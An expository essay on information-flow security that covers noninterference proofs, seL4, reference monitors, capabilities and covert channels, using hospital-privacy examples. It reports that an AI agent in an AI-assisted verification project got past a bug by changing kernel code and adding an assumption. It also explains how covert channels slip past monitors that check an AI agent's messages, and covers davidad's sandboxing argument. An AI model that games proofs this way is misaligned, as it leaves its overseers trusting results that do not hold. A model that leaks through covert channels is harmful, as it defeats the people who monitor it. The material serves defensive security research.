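Suppose a program uses the number of nights a patient will spend in hospital, n, which is public, and a secret s, which is 1 if she has a tumour and 0 if she doesn't. It sends her employer the number m:

1. a := n + s
2. b := n − s
3. m := a + b
4. m := m / 2

Denning's labels would mark m as secret, because the program computes it from a and b, which both depend on s. But s cancels out, so the program does not leak it.

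One way to prove this is *self-composition*, which places a copy of the program, with every variable renamed (n′, s′ and so on), after the original. Noninterference for the original then becomes an ordinary requirement on a single eight-line program: if n = n′ at the start, then m = m′ at the end, whatever s and s′ are. The table shows one run of the combined program, with n = n′ = 6.

| Line | First copy, s = 0 | Second copy, s′ = 1 |
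|---|---|---|
| a := n + s | a = 6 | a′ = 7 |
| b := n − s | b = 6 | b′ = 5 |
| m := a + b | m = 12 | m′ = 12 |
| m := m / 2 | m = 6 | m′ = 6 |

Testing one pair of inputs doesn't establish the result for every pair, but algebra does. At the end, m = ((n + s) + (n − s)) / 2 = n, and likewise m′ = n′, so m = m′ whenever n = n′. If line 2 were mistyped as b := n + s, the program would send n + s instead of n. The same inputs would then give 6 and 7, so this one run of the combined program would expose the leak.

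Clarkson and Schneider proved that the method works for any k-safety hyperproperty, using k copies that run in parallel. Engineers can then use the standard technique for safety properties, which is to find a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. The unwinding theorem's proof also compared two copies of a machine. The drawback is that the number of combined states grows quickly, since a machine with a million states has a trillion pairs of states.

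In *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) designed HyperLTL, a logic for stating such policies in a form a computer can check. Its formulas can refer to several runs at once. One of their policies requires any two runs that start with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs throughout. Their prototype could check policies like this, but its running time grew exponentially with program size, which they called impractical for real-world programs.

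Some policies also require another run to exist. Generalized noninterference, for example, requires that for any two runs there be a third that combines the secret inputs of one with everything the outsider saw in the other. Two runs alone can't show that a system violates this policy, because the required third run might be among the system's other runs. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, handle such policies by including copies of the system in the conclusion as well as in the assumptions, so the claim to prove is that if two runs belong to the system, some third run of the system has the required form. Their method works with tools that engineers already use to check high-level designs, but a result about a design is useful only if it still holds for the finished program.

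### The refinement paradox

Engineers often start with a specification that leaves some choices open and then settle those choices one by one. Each step, called a *refinement*, removes some of the behaviours the specification allowed. Refinement can break a hyperproperty, but it can't break a trace property, because if every run was acceptable before, the remaining runs still are.

Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that holds a secret bit h and may output 0, 1 or h. The policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. One refinement of the system always outputs h.

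| Secret h | Possible outputs of the original | Output of the refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The original satisfies the policy. The refinement reveals the secret every time, although it does nothing that the original couldn't have done.

Researchers call this the *refinement paradox*. Guttman's *Information Flow, Distributed Systems, and Refinement, by Example* says that Morgan traced it to Jacob, who did not use the term. Graham-Cumming and Sanders (1991) wrote that refining a system's functions was already known not to preserve its security. Clarkson and Schneider credit McLean with first formalising security policies as properties of sets of runs. They also list his work among earlier studies that examined which refinements are safe for particular policies.

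The refinement paradox seems to come from two meanings of "may". In a specification, "the system may output 0 or 1" can mean that the system will choose unpredictably each time, or that the designer hasn't decided yet. Only the first protects a secret, but refinement treats both the same way. Hidden choices of this kind also help dishonest insiders. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* links the paradox to a "mole" who leaks information through an agreed code, much as Wittbold and Johnson's insider did.

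### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to leave no open choices that an outsider could see. Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf took this approach in *Non-interference through Determinism*. A related condition, *observational determinism*, requires that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. The system that may output 0, 1 or h fails this condition, so nobody can call it secure and then refine it into a system that leaks.

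But observational determinism also forbids harmless randomness. For example, the illness survey with the fair random bit fails because its report can differ between two runs that look the same at first, even though the report tells the employer nothing about the worker's health. The usual definition also misses some leaks. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues point out that a program that counts down from h to zero satisfies the definition, although anyone who times the program can estimate h.

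More generally, a policy survives refinement if it is *closed under subsets*, meaning that any system that satisfies it will still satisfy it after some runs are removed. Every hypersafety policy is closed in this way, because removing runs can't create a forbidden set of runs. Generalized noninterference isn't, because refinement can remove the third run it requires. Requiring closure therefore rules out policies that protect a secret by keeping other explanations of what an observer sees possible.

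Another approach is to change what counts as a refinement. The Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* describes the institute's method, in which a specification is a condition on programs instead of a set of runs, so every later step has to keep the whole condition, including any hyperproperty in it. The examples so far are simple. *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (Kammüller, 2024) extends Morgan's solution for sequential programs to infrastructures that include human actors and their policies.

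The same thing can happen in an office without software. Suppose that when employers ask about an absent patient, a hospital lets a clerk either confirm the dates or promise to call back, whatever the diagnosis. After a few months, she habitually confirms the dates at once for minor illnesses and calls back about serious ones, because she wants to be careful with those. An employer who has dealt with her before can now infer a serious illness from "I'll call you back", even though the policy allowed every reply she gave.

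The hospital could apply observational determinism by giving her a script with one reply for everyone, but then she couldn't use her judgement when, say, an employer calls because a patient has collapsed at work. She could instead toss a coin before each call, which would keep both replies equally likely for every illness. A probabilistic policy would accept this, but observational determinism would not. In either case, the policy has to state how she chooses, because a list of permitted replies alone doesn't protect anyone.

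### What researchers have proved about real systems

The best-known proof of information-flow security for a working system is for seL4, a *microkernel* (a small program that controls what all the other programs on a computer can access). In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that the microkernel can prevent information from flowing between groups of programs, called partitions, except along permitted routes. The proof is 27,756 lines long and covers all 8,830 lines of the microkernel's C code, and a computer checked every step.

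Murray and colleagues proved the property for a shorter specification and then relied on an earlier proof that the C code refines it. This required a property that refinement preserves, so they had to remove every open choice that a program outside the kernel could see. In several places, the C code settled such a choice using data that the specification left out, which created a potential leak. Making the specification more definite took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, compared with 26 for the security proof itself. Even so, they estimated that working directly on the C code would have taken about ten times the effort.

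The proof also revealed leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a partition that gave up its own reference might find out whether another partition still had one. Murray and colleagues prevented this by requiring whoever sets up the system to keep a spare reference that no partition can delete.

Their theorem also assumes that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and start-up code work correctly. It requires that devices not write directly to memory and that all interrupts except the timer's be off. It doesn't cover timing leaks. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later reported a proof that the kernel's binary code matches its C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes work on timing as still under way.

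In *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues examined eleven verified systems and found four kinds of specification called "noninterference". The original kind hides what other parties did, while the kind used for seL4, called *nonleakage*, hides what they have stored but not the fact that they acted. For example, the original kind would stop a patient's employer from learning that she had been to the hospital, while nonleakage would hide only what the doctors found. One of the systems, NiStar, enforces owner-controlled labels like those of HiStar and has a proof of the original kind. None of the eleven systems was multithreaded.

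### What a proof leaves open

In *BP*, Toby Murray, the first author of the seL4 proof, and van Oorschot (2018) discuss how people misread such results. They stress that a proof applies to a model of a system, so it can be valid while the real system is insecure. In the seL4 paper, Murray and colleagues had warned that a processor might contain state that the kernel never reads and fails to clear, through which one partition could signal to another. Within a month of their writing this, Anna Lyons found such a channel on a processor for which they had verified the kernel.

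A proof's conditions can also make it less useful. Some designers want seL4 to isolate memory and can tolerate small leaks through interrupts, but the theorem guarantees them nothing unless they turn interrupts off. Murray and van Oorschot also note that changes made for the sake of a proof may not stop any real attack and may create new openings for attack. They still see value in proofs, partly because a proof lets a reviewer skip thousands of lines of code and focus on the assumptions.

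For a policy about a person's boundary, those assumptions would include a list of everything an outsider can observe.

### Cheaper proofs

Until recently, the main obstacle to proof was the amount of work it took. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the kernel's design, documentation, implementation and original correctness proof took about 25 person-years. AI has since greatly reduced the work required. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a teaching operating system with a kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. AI agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof and specification, while the two researchers designed the overall approach and redirected the agents when they went wrong. Even if both researchers worked on it every day, they spent less than seven person-months. The totals aren't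 strictly comparable, because the seL4 figure includes building the kernel and a good deal of new research. But the xv6 proof covers several processors running at once and goes down to the hardware's individual steps, which the original seL4 proof did not attempt.

Other results from 2026 suggest the same. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), Hickey describes directing AI agents for five weeks to produce a chain of verified components, from application code to a processor design. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) reports that OpenAI took 17 hours to check a 166-page mathematical proof by computer, and estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours.

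Kaashoek and Zeldovich's main theorem limits what may appear on the screen in any one run. For example, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the computer may print only that or one of certain error messages. They say explicitly that they haven't proved that one process can't leak data to another, so none of this is yet a proof of noninterference. Agents might be able to tackle that too, because self-composition turns it into an ordinary proof about a larger system made of two copies of xv6, but nobody has yet shown how much work it would take.

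When proofs are easier to produce, it also becomes more important to read what they prove. Late in the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that their theorem about recovering files after a crash was empty because it assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh disk each time. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document that they hadn't read in full. Another time, an agent got past a bug it hadn't noticed by changing the kernel's code and adding an assumption. The proof checker can't detect an empty theorem, since its proof is valid. A person has to read the definitions behind the theorem. For the theorem about the screen, these come to 4,627 lines, not counting the model of the processor.

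### A person has only one history

All these methods require access to a system's other runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe an observer who can reset a system at any time and run it again. An engineer can do that with a program, or analyse its code to cover every input at once. But nobody can reset the hospital clerk to this morning and repeat the phone call with a different diagnosis in the file.

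The other runs therefore have to come from a model of what she would have done, which can be based on her other calls. Suppose an auditor finds that she promised to call back in 90 of 100 calls about serious illnesses and in 10 of 100 calls about minor ones. A promise to call back is then nine-to-one evidence of a serious illness, provided that the calls were otherwise similar and her habits didn't change. The auditor could also place test calls about invented patients, but would have to assume that she doesn't recognise them as tests. For a patient who hears a diagnosis only once, there are no other calls to count. To judge whether her face gave the diagnosis away, someone has to estimate how she would have looked after better news, either from other people or from her behaviour on other days.

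Critch's measures have the same problem, because they depend on which histories an analyst treats as possible. If the analyst includes only a person's actual history, infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, whatever happened to her. To get a nonzero value, the analyst has to add histories that didn't happen, or treat different moments of her life as repeated trials of the same process.

A policy writer can avoid some of this by choosing a stricter rule that a single history can violate. The Bell–LaPadula rules are an example, and under Rushby's assumptions they guarantee noninterference. The hospital could also forbid a clerk who has opened a patient's medical file from speaking to that patient's employer afterwards. One day's records would be enough to show a violation, and a system that checks each call before connecting it could prevent one. But like the star property, such a rule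 would also forbid harmless conversations.

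## Making every crossing pass a check: reference monitors

A hospital switchboard could refuse to connect a clerk to a patient's employer once she has opened that patient's file. This protects the patient only if the clerk has no other phone, can't reprogram the switchboard, and can't exploit a flaw in how it applies the rule. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) set the same three requirements for computers. The report, written for a US Air Force panel, concerned malicious users, people with legitimate access to a shared computer who write programs to get at everything else on it.

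### Anderson's three requirements

The panel recommended building systems around a *reference monitor*. It checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- Every attempt must go through the monitor.
- Nobody may be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

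Anderson's example of a failure was the Honeywell HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own part of memory. But to read a file, the program had to call on the operating system, which did most of its work with that check switched off. The operating system itself didn't qualify as a monitor. It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and test teams had broken into it several times, so it wasn't tamperproof either.

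Break-in tests can reveal flaws in a reference monitor but can't show that none remain. Showing that takes a proof, which is easier when the monitor is small. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson took "small enough" to mean capable of proof. The monitor can be larger now that AI agents can write much of the proof.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) turned the requirement that every attempt go through the monitor into a design principle called *complete mediation*. The system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were wary of saving time by reusing the results of earlier checks. If at noon a patient withdraws her insurer's permission to see her records, a system that reuses an approval from that morning will keep sending them.

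### When access rules guarantee noninterference

Rushby proved a theorem about what a monitor achieves against leaks, which Anderson's requirements don't cover. He divided a machine's state into named locations, each holding a value. The set observe(u) contains the locations whose values domain u may observe, and alter(u) contains those whose values it may change. Two states look alike to u if every location in observe(u) has the same value in both.

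Let s(n) be the value of location n in state s, and let s′ and t′ be the states that follow s and t after an action a. Rushby's three *reference monitor assumptions* are:

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | What an action returns depends only on what its domain may observe | If s and t look alike to dom(a), then output(s, a) = output(t, a) |
| New values | Any value an action writes depends only on what its domain may observe | If s and t look alike to dom(a), and a changes n in at least one of them, then s′(n) = t′(n) |
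| Permitted changes | An action changes only what its domain may alter | If s′(n) ≠ s(n), then n ∈ alter(dom(a)) |

The assumption about new values applies only to locations that the action changes. A location that the domain can't observe may hold different values in s and t, and if the action doesn't change it, those values should still differ afterwards.

The theorem says that such a machine satisfies noninterference if its access rules also meet two conditions:

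- **Nested views:** if u ⇝ v, then observe(u) ⊆ observe(v).
- **Permitted writing:** if n ∈ alter(u) and n ∈ observe(v), then u ⇝ v.

The proof consists of checking the three conditions of the unwinding theorem. Output consistency is the same as the assumption about outputs. For local respect, suppose an action changes something u can observe. The action's domain must have permission to alter that location, so the permitted writing condition implies that the domain may interfere with u.

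Step consistency takes longer to prove. Suppose states s and t look alike to u, someone performs action a in both, and n is a location that u may observe.

1. If a leaves n alone in both states, n still has the same value in both.
2. If a changes n in either state, dom(a) has permission to alter n, so dom(a) ⇝ u.
3. By nested views, u can then observe everything dom(a) can, so s and t also look alike to dom(a).
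4. By the assumption about new values, n ends up with the same value in both.

The Bell–LaPadula rules follow as a corollary if the labels and access tables stay fixed. If u may alter n and v may observe n, the star property gives label(u) ≤ label(n), where ≤ means "is dominated by", and the simple-security property gives label(n) ≤ label(v). So label(u) ≤ label(v), which is what the policy requires for u ⇝ v. To make the views nested, we can treat every domain as able to observe everything its label dominates, even if the access table gives it less. This is safe because a machine that meets the assumptions with smaller views also meets them with larger ones.

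Critch's boundary needs a different version. Its arrows form a loop, so nested views would require all four parts to observe the same locations, and E could then change nothing that any part observes. The intransitive definition of noninterference doesn't need the nested-views condition, because weak step consistency already assumes that the two states look alike to dom(a), which is all that nested views contributed to the proof. The remaining condition is that the environment may not write to any location that the agent's inside or actions read from, and the inside may not write to any location that its perceptions or the environment read from. An engineer could enforce this for a software agent by giving it an inbox and an outbox in separate parts of memory.

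### A calendar with three possible faults

A small example shows why the theorem needs all three assumptions. A hospital computer has two locations, a diagnosis d and a calendar entry c, both starting at 0. The surgeon may observe both but alter only d. The employer may observe and alter only c. The employer may interfere with the surgeon, but not vice versa.

There are three actions. The surgeon's *record* sets d to 1, the employer's *clear* sets c to 0, and the employer's *read* returns c.

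| Fault in the program | Assumption that fails | Actions before the reading | Reading | Reading after the purge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | record, clear | 0 | 0 |
| *Read* returns d | Outputs | record | 1 | 0 |
| *Clear* sets c to d | New values | record, clear | 1 | 0 |
| *Record* also sets c to 1 | Permitted changes | record | 1 | 0 |

The access rules are identical in all four rows, so an auditor who read only the rules would approve every version. Someone also has to examine the code, which is why Anderson wanted it to be small. The theorem also covers only the locations that someone has named, so it doesn't rule out covert channels through anything else.

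### What a monitor can't enforce

A monitor sees only what a program is doing now and what it has done so far. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the consequences for mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it just before it would break the policy. These include reference monitors and firewalls, but not compilers, which can examine all of a program's possible runs in advance. A policy that such a monitor enforces must have three features:

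- It judges each run separately, because the monitor can't see the others.
- If it forbids an unfinished run, it forbids every continuation too, because the program might stop at that point.
- It rejects every forbidden run after a finite number of steps.

Any policy with these features is a safety property. Noninterference isn't one, so Schneider concluded that monitors meant to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy.

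His example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. But this rule would stop the four-line program that reads whether a patient has a tumour and then tells her employer only how many nights she will be in hospital.

A more sophisticated monitor wouldn't necessarily help. The typing error described earlier would make that program send n + s, the number of nights plus the secret bit. If the patient is staying six nights and has no tumour, the correct and faulty programs both read the file and send 6, so a monitor that observes only file reads and messages can't distinguish them.

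Suppose the monitor lets the 6 through. If the patient does have a tumour, the faulty program will try to send 7. Letting the 7 through reveals the tumour, but so does blocking it, because an employer who expected a 6 gets nothing. To protect the patient from the faulty program, the monitor therefore has to block the harmless 6 too, which means blocking the correct program as well. A monitor that could rewrite messages might replace the 7 with a 6, but it would already need to have the right answer.

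Safety properties at least survive refinement. They are also easy to combine, because running several monitors on the same program enforces all of their policies.

Monitors are weak at guaranteeing that something will happen. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, a monitor can't make an insurer answer a patient's letters. A monitor also can't enforce a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds, even though the rule is a safety property, because the monitor can't stop time from passing.

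### Object capabilities

A monitor with an access list must identify who is making each request. An alternative is to issue *capabilities*, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder may use the object they name. In an *object-capability* system, the ticket is the reference a program uses to reach the object. A program can't reach an object unless it has been given a reference, so there is no separate check for a programmer to forget. Anderson's requirements then apply to whatever stops programs from forging references, such as the seL4 microkernel or a programming language.

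Capabilities make it easier to limit what a helper can do. On most computers, a billing program that the surgeon starts can open every file she can open. In a capability system, she can give the program a reference to the cost of one operation and nothing else.

Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson see this as a model of how humans and AI systems could respect one another's boundaries. In *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches*, Duettmann compares it to sending a present. The sender gives the courier the package but keeps her house keys, so she risks losing the package but not being burgled. The clerk who accepts the package can pass it to a driver, and neither needs to know why she is sending it.

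In *Gaming the Future*, an updated version of a three-author book, Duettmann (2024) says that a voluntary action depends only on a player's "internal logic". This is close to Critch's zero infiltration, in which the environment affects an agent's decisions only through the agent's perceptions. Duettmann adds that people tend to consent to what they expect to benefit them. As a rule of thumb, voluntary dealings therefore make someone better off and nobody worse off.

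The package example makes a good case for granting only the access that a request needs. The argument about voluntary dealings is weaker. Like Critch's test of consent, Duettmann's definition of a voluntary action doesn't rule out threats or forged test results, because a patient still responds to both through her own internal logic. And if the insurer's clerk sells her diagnosis to her employer, the clerk and the employer may both gain, but she loses.

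Delegation is also riskier with a medical file than with a package. Once the surgeon's office has a reference to the file, it can pass the reference to the clerk, who can pass it to the employer, all without asking the patient. The patient could instead give the office a reference to a go-between that forwards requests until she switches it off.

### Mediators in the physical world

In software, an object can be out of reach of anyone who lacks a reference to it, but a person is always exposed to light, sound, chemicals and force. These act on her without any access request, and no single component intercepts them all. Anderson didn't need his monitor to handle this problem, because he assumed that other measures would protect the building, terminals and communication lines and establish who each user was.

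People do have some partial protections, and Anderson's requirements are a useful way to compare them:

| Protection | Does everything go through it? | Can others tamper with it? | Can anyone verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | No: food, air, light and sound have other ways in | Yes, with a blade | No: it has no specification |
| Blood–brain barrier (tightly joined cells lining the brain's blood vessels) | No: it covers only what arrives in the blood, and some parts of the brain lack it | Yes: inflammation can open it, and so can doctors using ultrasound | Only in part, by testing one substance at a time |
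| Locked room | No: voices and radio signals pass through walls | Yes, by picking the lock or copying the key | Largely, since locks and walls are simple |
| Law | No: it usually acts afterwards, and only if someone complains | Yes, through bribery or intimidation | No: it is too large and open to interpretation |

None of them meets all three requirements. Skin and the blood–brain barrier also have a more basic limitation, because they filter substances by chemistry and not by whether anyone has permission. A sedative that a stranger slips into a poker player's drink reaches her brain as easily as an anaesthetic she has agreed to. A lock comes closer to checking permission but, like a capability, it admits whoever holds the key.

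The law does worst at checking everything in advance, but a court can consider things that a monitor can't. It can ask whether the patient consented, and whether she would have kept her job if the clerk had said nothing. The second question is about a run that never happened, which Schneider's monitors can't take into account. The court's answer is only an estimate, though, and it comes after the employer has learned the diagnosis.

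A more practical approach is to put the monitor around the machines that might act on a person. The controller of a drug pump can check every dose against a limit and a list of who may change it, and a monitor can check an AI agent's commands in the same way. The pump's monitor can't stop a nurse from injecting a drug with a syringe, but it covers every dose the pump gives.

Halting a machine can also be dangerous. If a monitor freezes a surgical robot during an incision, the patient keeps bleeding, just as the clock kept running in Schneider's example. A policy for such a robot has to specify what happens after a refusal, including who takes over the operation.

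## Finding the flows the policy left out: covert channels

A monitor can check every request for access and still miss information that leaves without a request. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls having just proved that an experimental operating-system kernel satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model when its designer explained how it could leak. A program handling secrets could signal to a program with a lower clearance by using up the disk quota, which the second program could detect. The model governs access to labelled objects, and the remaining disk space was not one of them. The leak did not depend on a malfunction; according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, such a channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly.

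### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) introduced the term "covert channel". Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called a service. Suppose a hospital uses a company's program to analyse patients' scans. The program has to see the scans, but the company must not get them. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the *confinement problem*.

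Access controls can keep the program away from the hospital's other files, but the program can still give wrong results or pass the scans to the company. Wrong results leave evidence that the hospital can use to claim compensation, while a leak usually leaves none.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

| Kind of channel | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anything the service can write and an unconfined program can read | The program leaves a file where the company can find it |
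| Legitimate | An output that the service has good reason to send its owner | The program varies the amount on its bill |
| Covert | An effect that nobody designed to carry information | The program slows the computer down, and the company's other programs notice |

Millen notes that researchers now call storage channels covert too. If we treat the program as an agent, Critch's exfiltration measure includes storage and covert channels but not the bill, because sending the bill is one of the program's actions.

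Lampson assumed that the service keeps nothing in its own memory from one job to the next. He then proposed four rules:

- **Total isolation:** the service calls no other program. This is enough to confine it but impractical, because even a request to the operating system can leak something.
- **Transitivity:** any program that the service calls must be either trusted or confined too.
- **Masking:** the customer determines everything the service puts into legitimate and covert channels.
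- **Enforcement:** the operating system makes the service's effects on covert channels match what the customer specified.

Under masking, the hospital writes its own bill. Lampson compared this to a purchase order. The company publishes its prices, the hospital works out what it owes, and the company can refuse the job.

### What masking costs

Masking a channel makes a program's visible behaviour the same whatever its secrets are. Suppose the program takes 10 minutes to analyse a clear scan and an hour to analyse one that shows a tumour. If one scan in a hundred shows a tumour, the average is 10.5 minutes. Hiding the difference requires every scan to appear to take an hour, nearly six times the average. Other programs can't use the spare 50 minutes after a clear scan if they would notice the extra speed. Lampson mentions slowing a program down and adding unnecessary disk operations as ways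 to enforce masking.

Closing channels by dividing up a computer similarly wastes capacity. Gligor (1993) points out in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* that if each secrecy level gets a fixed share of memory, some memory will sit idle. Programs that share a processor or its connections to memory can affect one another's speed, even under the most carefully written operating system. The computer can prevent this by running programs from only one secrecy level at a time, but if every waiting program has a different level, all but one of its processors will sit idle.

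Lampson suggested limiting a channel's capacity as an alternative that takes fewer resources. One method, called "fuzzy time", makes the clocks that programs can read slightly and randomly wrong. Gligor reports that it slowed one computer by only 5–6%. This noise slows a channel but doesn't close it. Lampson observed that a suitable code can get a message through reliably if the program has any effect on the computer, however small.

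### Searching for channels

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, proposed a systematic search that can start from a description in English, a formal specification or the code. As Gligor describes it, the analyst does the following:

1. List the operations that users can perform and the attributes of shared resources that those operations can read or modify.
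2. Mark each combination R if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it.
3. Add indirect readings. If one operation reads x, and another sets x according to y, then the first operation indirectly reads y.
4. Look for attributes that one party can modify and another can read although the policy forbids a flow between them.
5. Discard the harmless cases, such as those in which the two parties may communicate anyway, and find out whether anyone could really use the others.

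Suppose a surgeon performs operations at a clinic where an employer also books check-ups for its staff:

| Operation | Who performs it | Diagnosis | Number of free appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a diagnosis | Surgeon | M | |
| Plan an operation | Surgeon | R | R, M |
| Book a check-up | Employer | R (added in step 3) | R, M |

The employer can learn something about a diagnosis without ever opening a medical file. Removing a tumour takes longer than most operations, so the number of free appointments depends partly on the diagnosis, and the employer sees that number when booking. How much the employer can learn depends on how many other patients the surgeon has.

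A matrix can only be as complete as the description used to build it. Gligor compared a matrix based on the manuals for a version of Unix with an automated analysis of the source code. For one of the three variables he examined, the manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations. Tools that follow flows mechanically through a specification tend instead to raise false alarms. In one system, such a tool raised 68 alarms, of which only 14 were covert channels. A more careful method, which took account of what the code did, took two programmer-years for one system.

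### Capacity in bits per second

Once analysts have found a channel, they estimate how fast it could carry information. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that take exactly t seconds to send. The capacity is:

C = lim (log₂ N(t)) / t as t → ∞

Suppose sending a 0 takes one second and sending a 1 takes two. Every message starts with a 0, which leaves t − 1 seconds for the rest, or with a 1, which leaves t − 2. So:

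N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

In the long run, N(t) grows by a factor x each second, where x² = x + 1. This gives x ≈ 1.618 and C = log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.69 bits per second. If the sender used equal numbers of 0s and 1s, each bit would take 1.5 seconds on average and the rate would be 0.67 bits per second. The capacity is higher because an efficient sender would use the quick symbol more often.

Capacity assumes a sender who is trying to communicate. *Covert and Side Channels* (Yan, 2025) uses "covert channel" only for that case and "side channel" when the communication is unintended. A patient's blush is a side channel, while a dishonest program that deliberately slows a computer is using a covert channel.

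### How much leakage is too much

In 1985 the US Department of Defense issued criteria for trusted computers, with guidelines on covert channels. The guidelines classed 100 bits per second as a high rate because, as Millen explains, many terminals ran at about that speed. They treated rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable for most uses, and recommended that systems be able to record use of any channel faster than 0.1 bits per second. Gligor, whose guide explained the criteria to manufacturers, wrote that no specific policy justified the two lower figures.

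The table shows how long various secrets would take to leak at each rate.

| Secret | Size | 100 bits per second | 1 bit per second | 0.1 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient has a tumour | 1 bit | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 2.6 seconds | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 43 minutes |
| Her surgeon's notes | 30 kilobytes | 40 minutes | 2.8 days | 28 days |
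| A detailed scan | 100 megabytes | 93 days | 25 years | 250 years |

A covert channel of 1 bit per second leaks about 10.8 kilobytes a day. That is a negligible part of the scan, but it could hold 337 encryption keys, and a single key may be enough to decrypt the scan.

A sensible limit therefore depends on how large a secret is and how long it has to stay secret. For a collection of 10,000 satellite images, Gligor would tolerate 10,000 bits per second, because an hour's leakage would reveal less than 0.2% of the collection. For a 64-bit key used for eight hours, he suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, since even 0.1 bits per second would leak the whole key in under 11 minutes.

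For a diagnosis that must stay secret for ten years, the same reasoning gives a limit of about three billionths of a bit per second, which effectively forbids the channel. For a secret of so few bits, it makes more sense to keep the program that holds it off any computer shared with outsiders.

Experts have also underestimated how fast these channels are. Van Vleck (1990), in *Timing Channels*, remembers telling a colleague in about 1976 that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later the colleague showed him two programs communicating through a timing channel at teletype speed. Yan lists rates from research papers of 7 kilobits to 4 megabits per second on modern hardware, with the highest on graphics processors. At 4 megabits per second, the scan would leak in 200 seconds.

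Using a covert channel takes some effort, since someone has to plant a program that finds the secret, encodes it and sends it to a receiver. Millen reports that when people at a workshop asked whether anyone had ever done this maliciously, Bob Morris answered "Yes". But *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* notes that a malicious user with a high clearance doesn't need such a channel. The insurer's clerk, for example, can telephone the patient's employer. Covert channels matter most when a program, such as an AI agent, has access to secrets and someone checks its ordinary messages.

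### Channels into a computation

Covert channels can also carry influence inward. In Gligor's example, a trusted employee uses an accounts program that prints cheques. The program contains hidden malicious code, and an untrusted user signals to it through a covert channel to make it issue cheques for questionable reasons. Limiting the channel's bits per second offers little protection here, because a single bit is enough to trigger a payment.

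In *Side-channels* (2022), davidad argued that learning a computer's secrets from outside is fundamentally different from learning about the outside world from within the computer. An outside observer can use a precise clock, a sensitive microphone or a magnetic sensor, since almost everything a physical machine does radiates some information. A program inside the computer has no such instruments. If the computer correctly executes a deterministic function, the result depends only on the function and its inputs, so it would be the same on any other machine. The program can therefore learn nothing about its surroundings except what its inputs contain, and perhaps that the machine has a certain amount of computing power.

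Davidad concluded that developers could keep an AI system built for a particular task from learning about, say, virology or human psychology. They would have to meet two conditions:

- The training data must be just as likely in a universe with different physics and different minds. Games of Go that a system plays against itself qualify, and text from the internet doesn't.
- The system must run without a clock, network access or any source of randomness, on memory that corrects its own errors.

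He thought neither would happen by default. So the argument offers no reassurance about a language model trained on much of the internet, because the facts are already in its training data.

Commenters raised several objections, including that a program could detect hardware errors, such as bits in memory flipped by cosmic rays. Davidad replied with measured rates of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours, so those rates imply between 0.0002 and 0.06 expected faults in the whole run. A run a hundred times as long might have as many as six, but davidad added that such faults are close to random and that a program could learn almost nothing useful about life on Earth from them.

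Timing is a more serious problem. Programs confined to a sandbox have managed to read data from outside it by exploiting flaws in processors. Davidad answered that these programs needed a clock or some other unpredictable function, which his second condition removes. A commenter objected that a program might find an unpredictable effect in the hardware and use it as a makeshift clock. The commenter also called the argument circular, since preventing all nondeterminism prevents this kind of leak by definition. That criticism is partly right, because the argument shows what engineers have to achieve without showing that they have achieved it. But davidad could point to blockchain programs, which already have to give identical results on many different machines.

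Number formats may also reveal information. Computers round decimals, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In a common format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program could use these differences to infer how the machine divides up a long sum. Davidad thought most features of these formats were natural enough that alien engineers would choose them too, and that developers should filter out the more arbitrary ones. The commenter replied that every small design choice still adds a few bits. The objection seems correct, but it doesn't refute the principle, because the rules of arithmetic are part of the function being computed. Developers would have to examine those rules as carefully as the training data.

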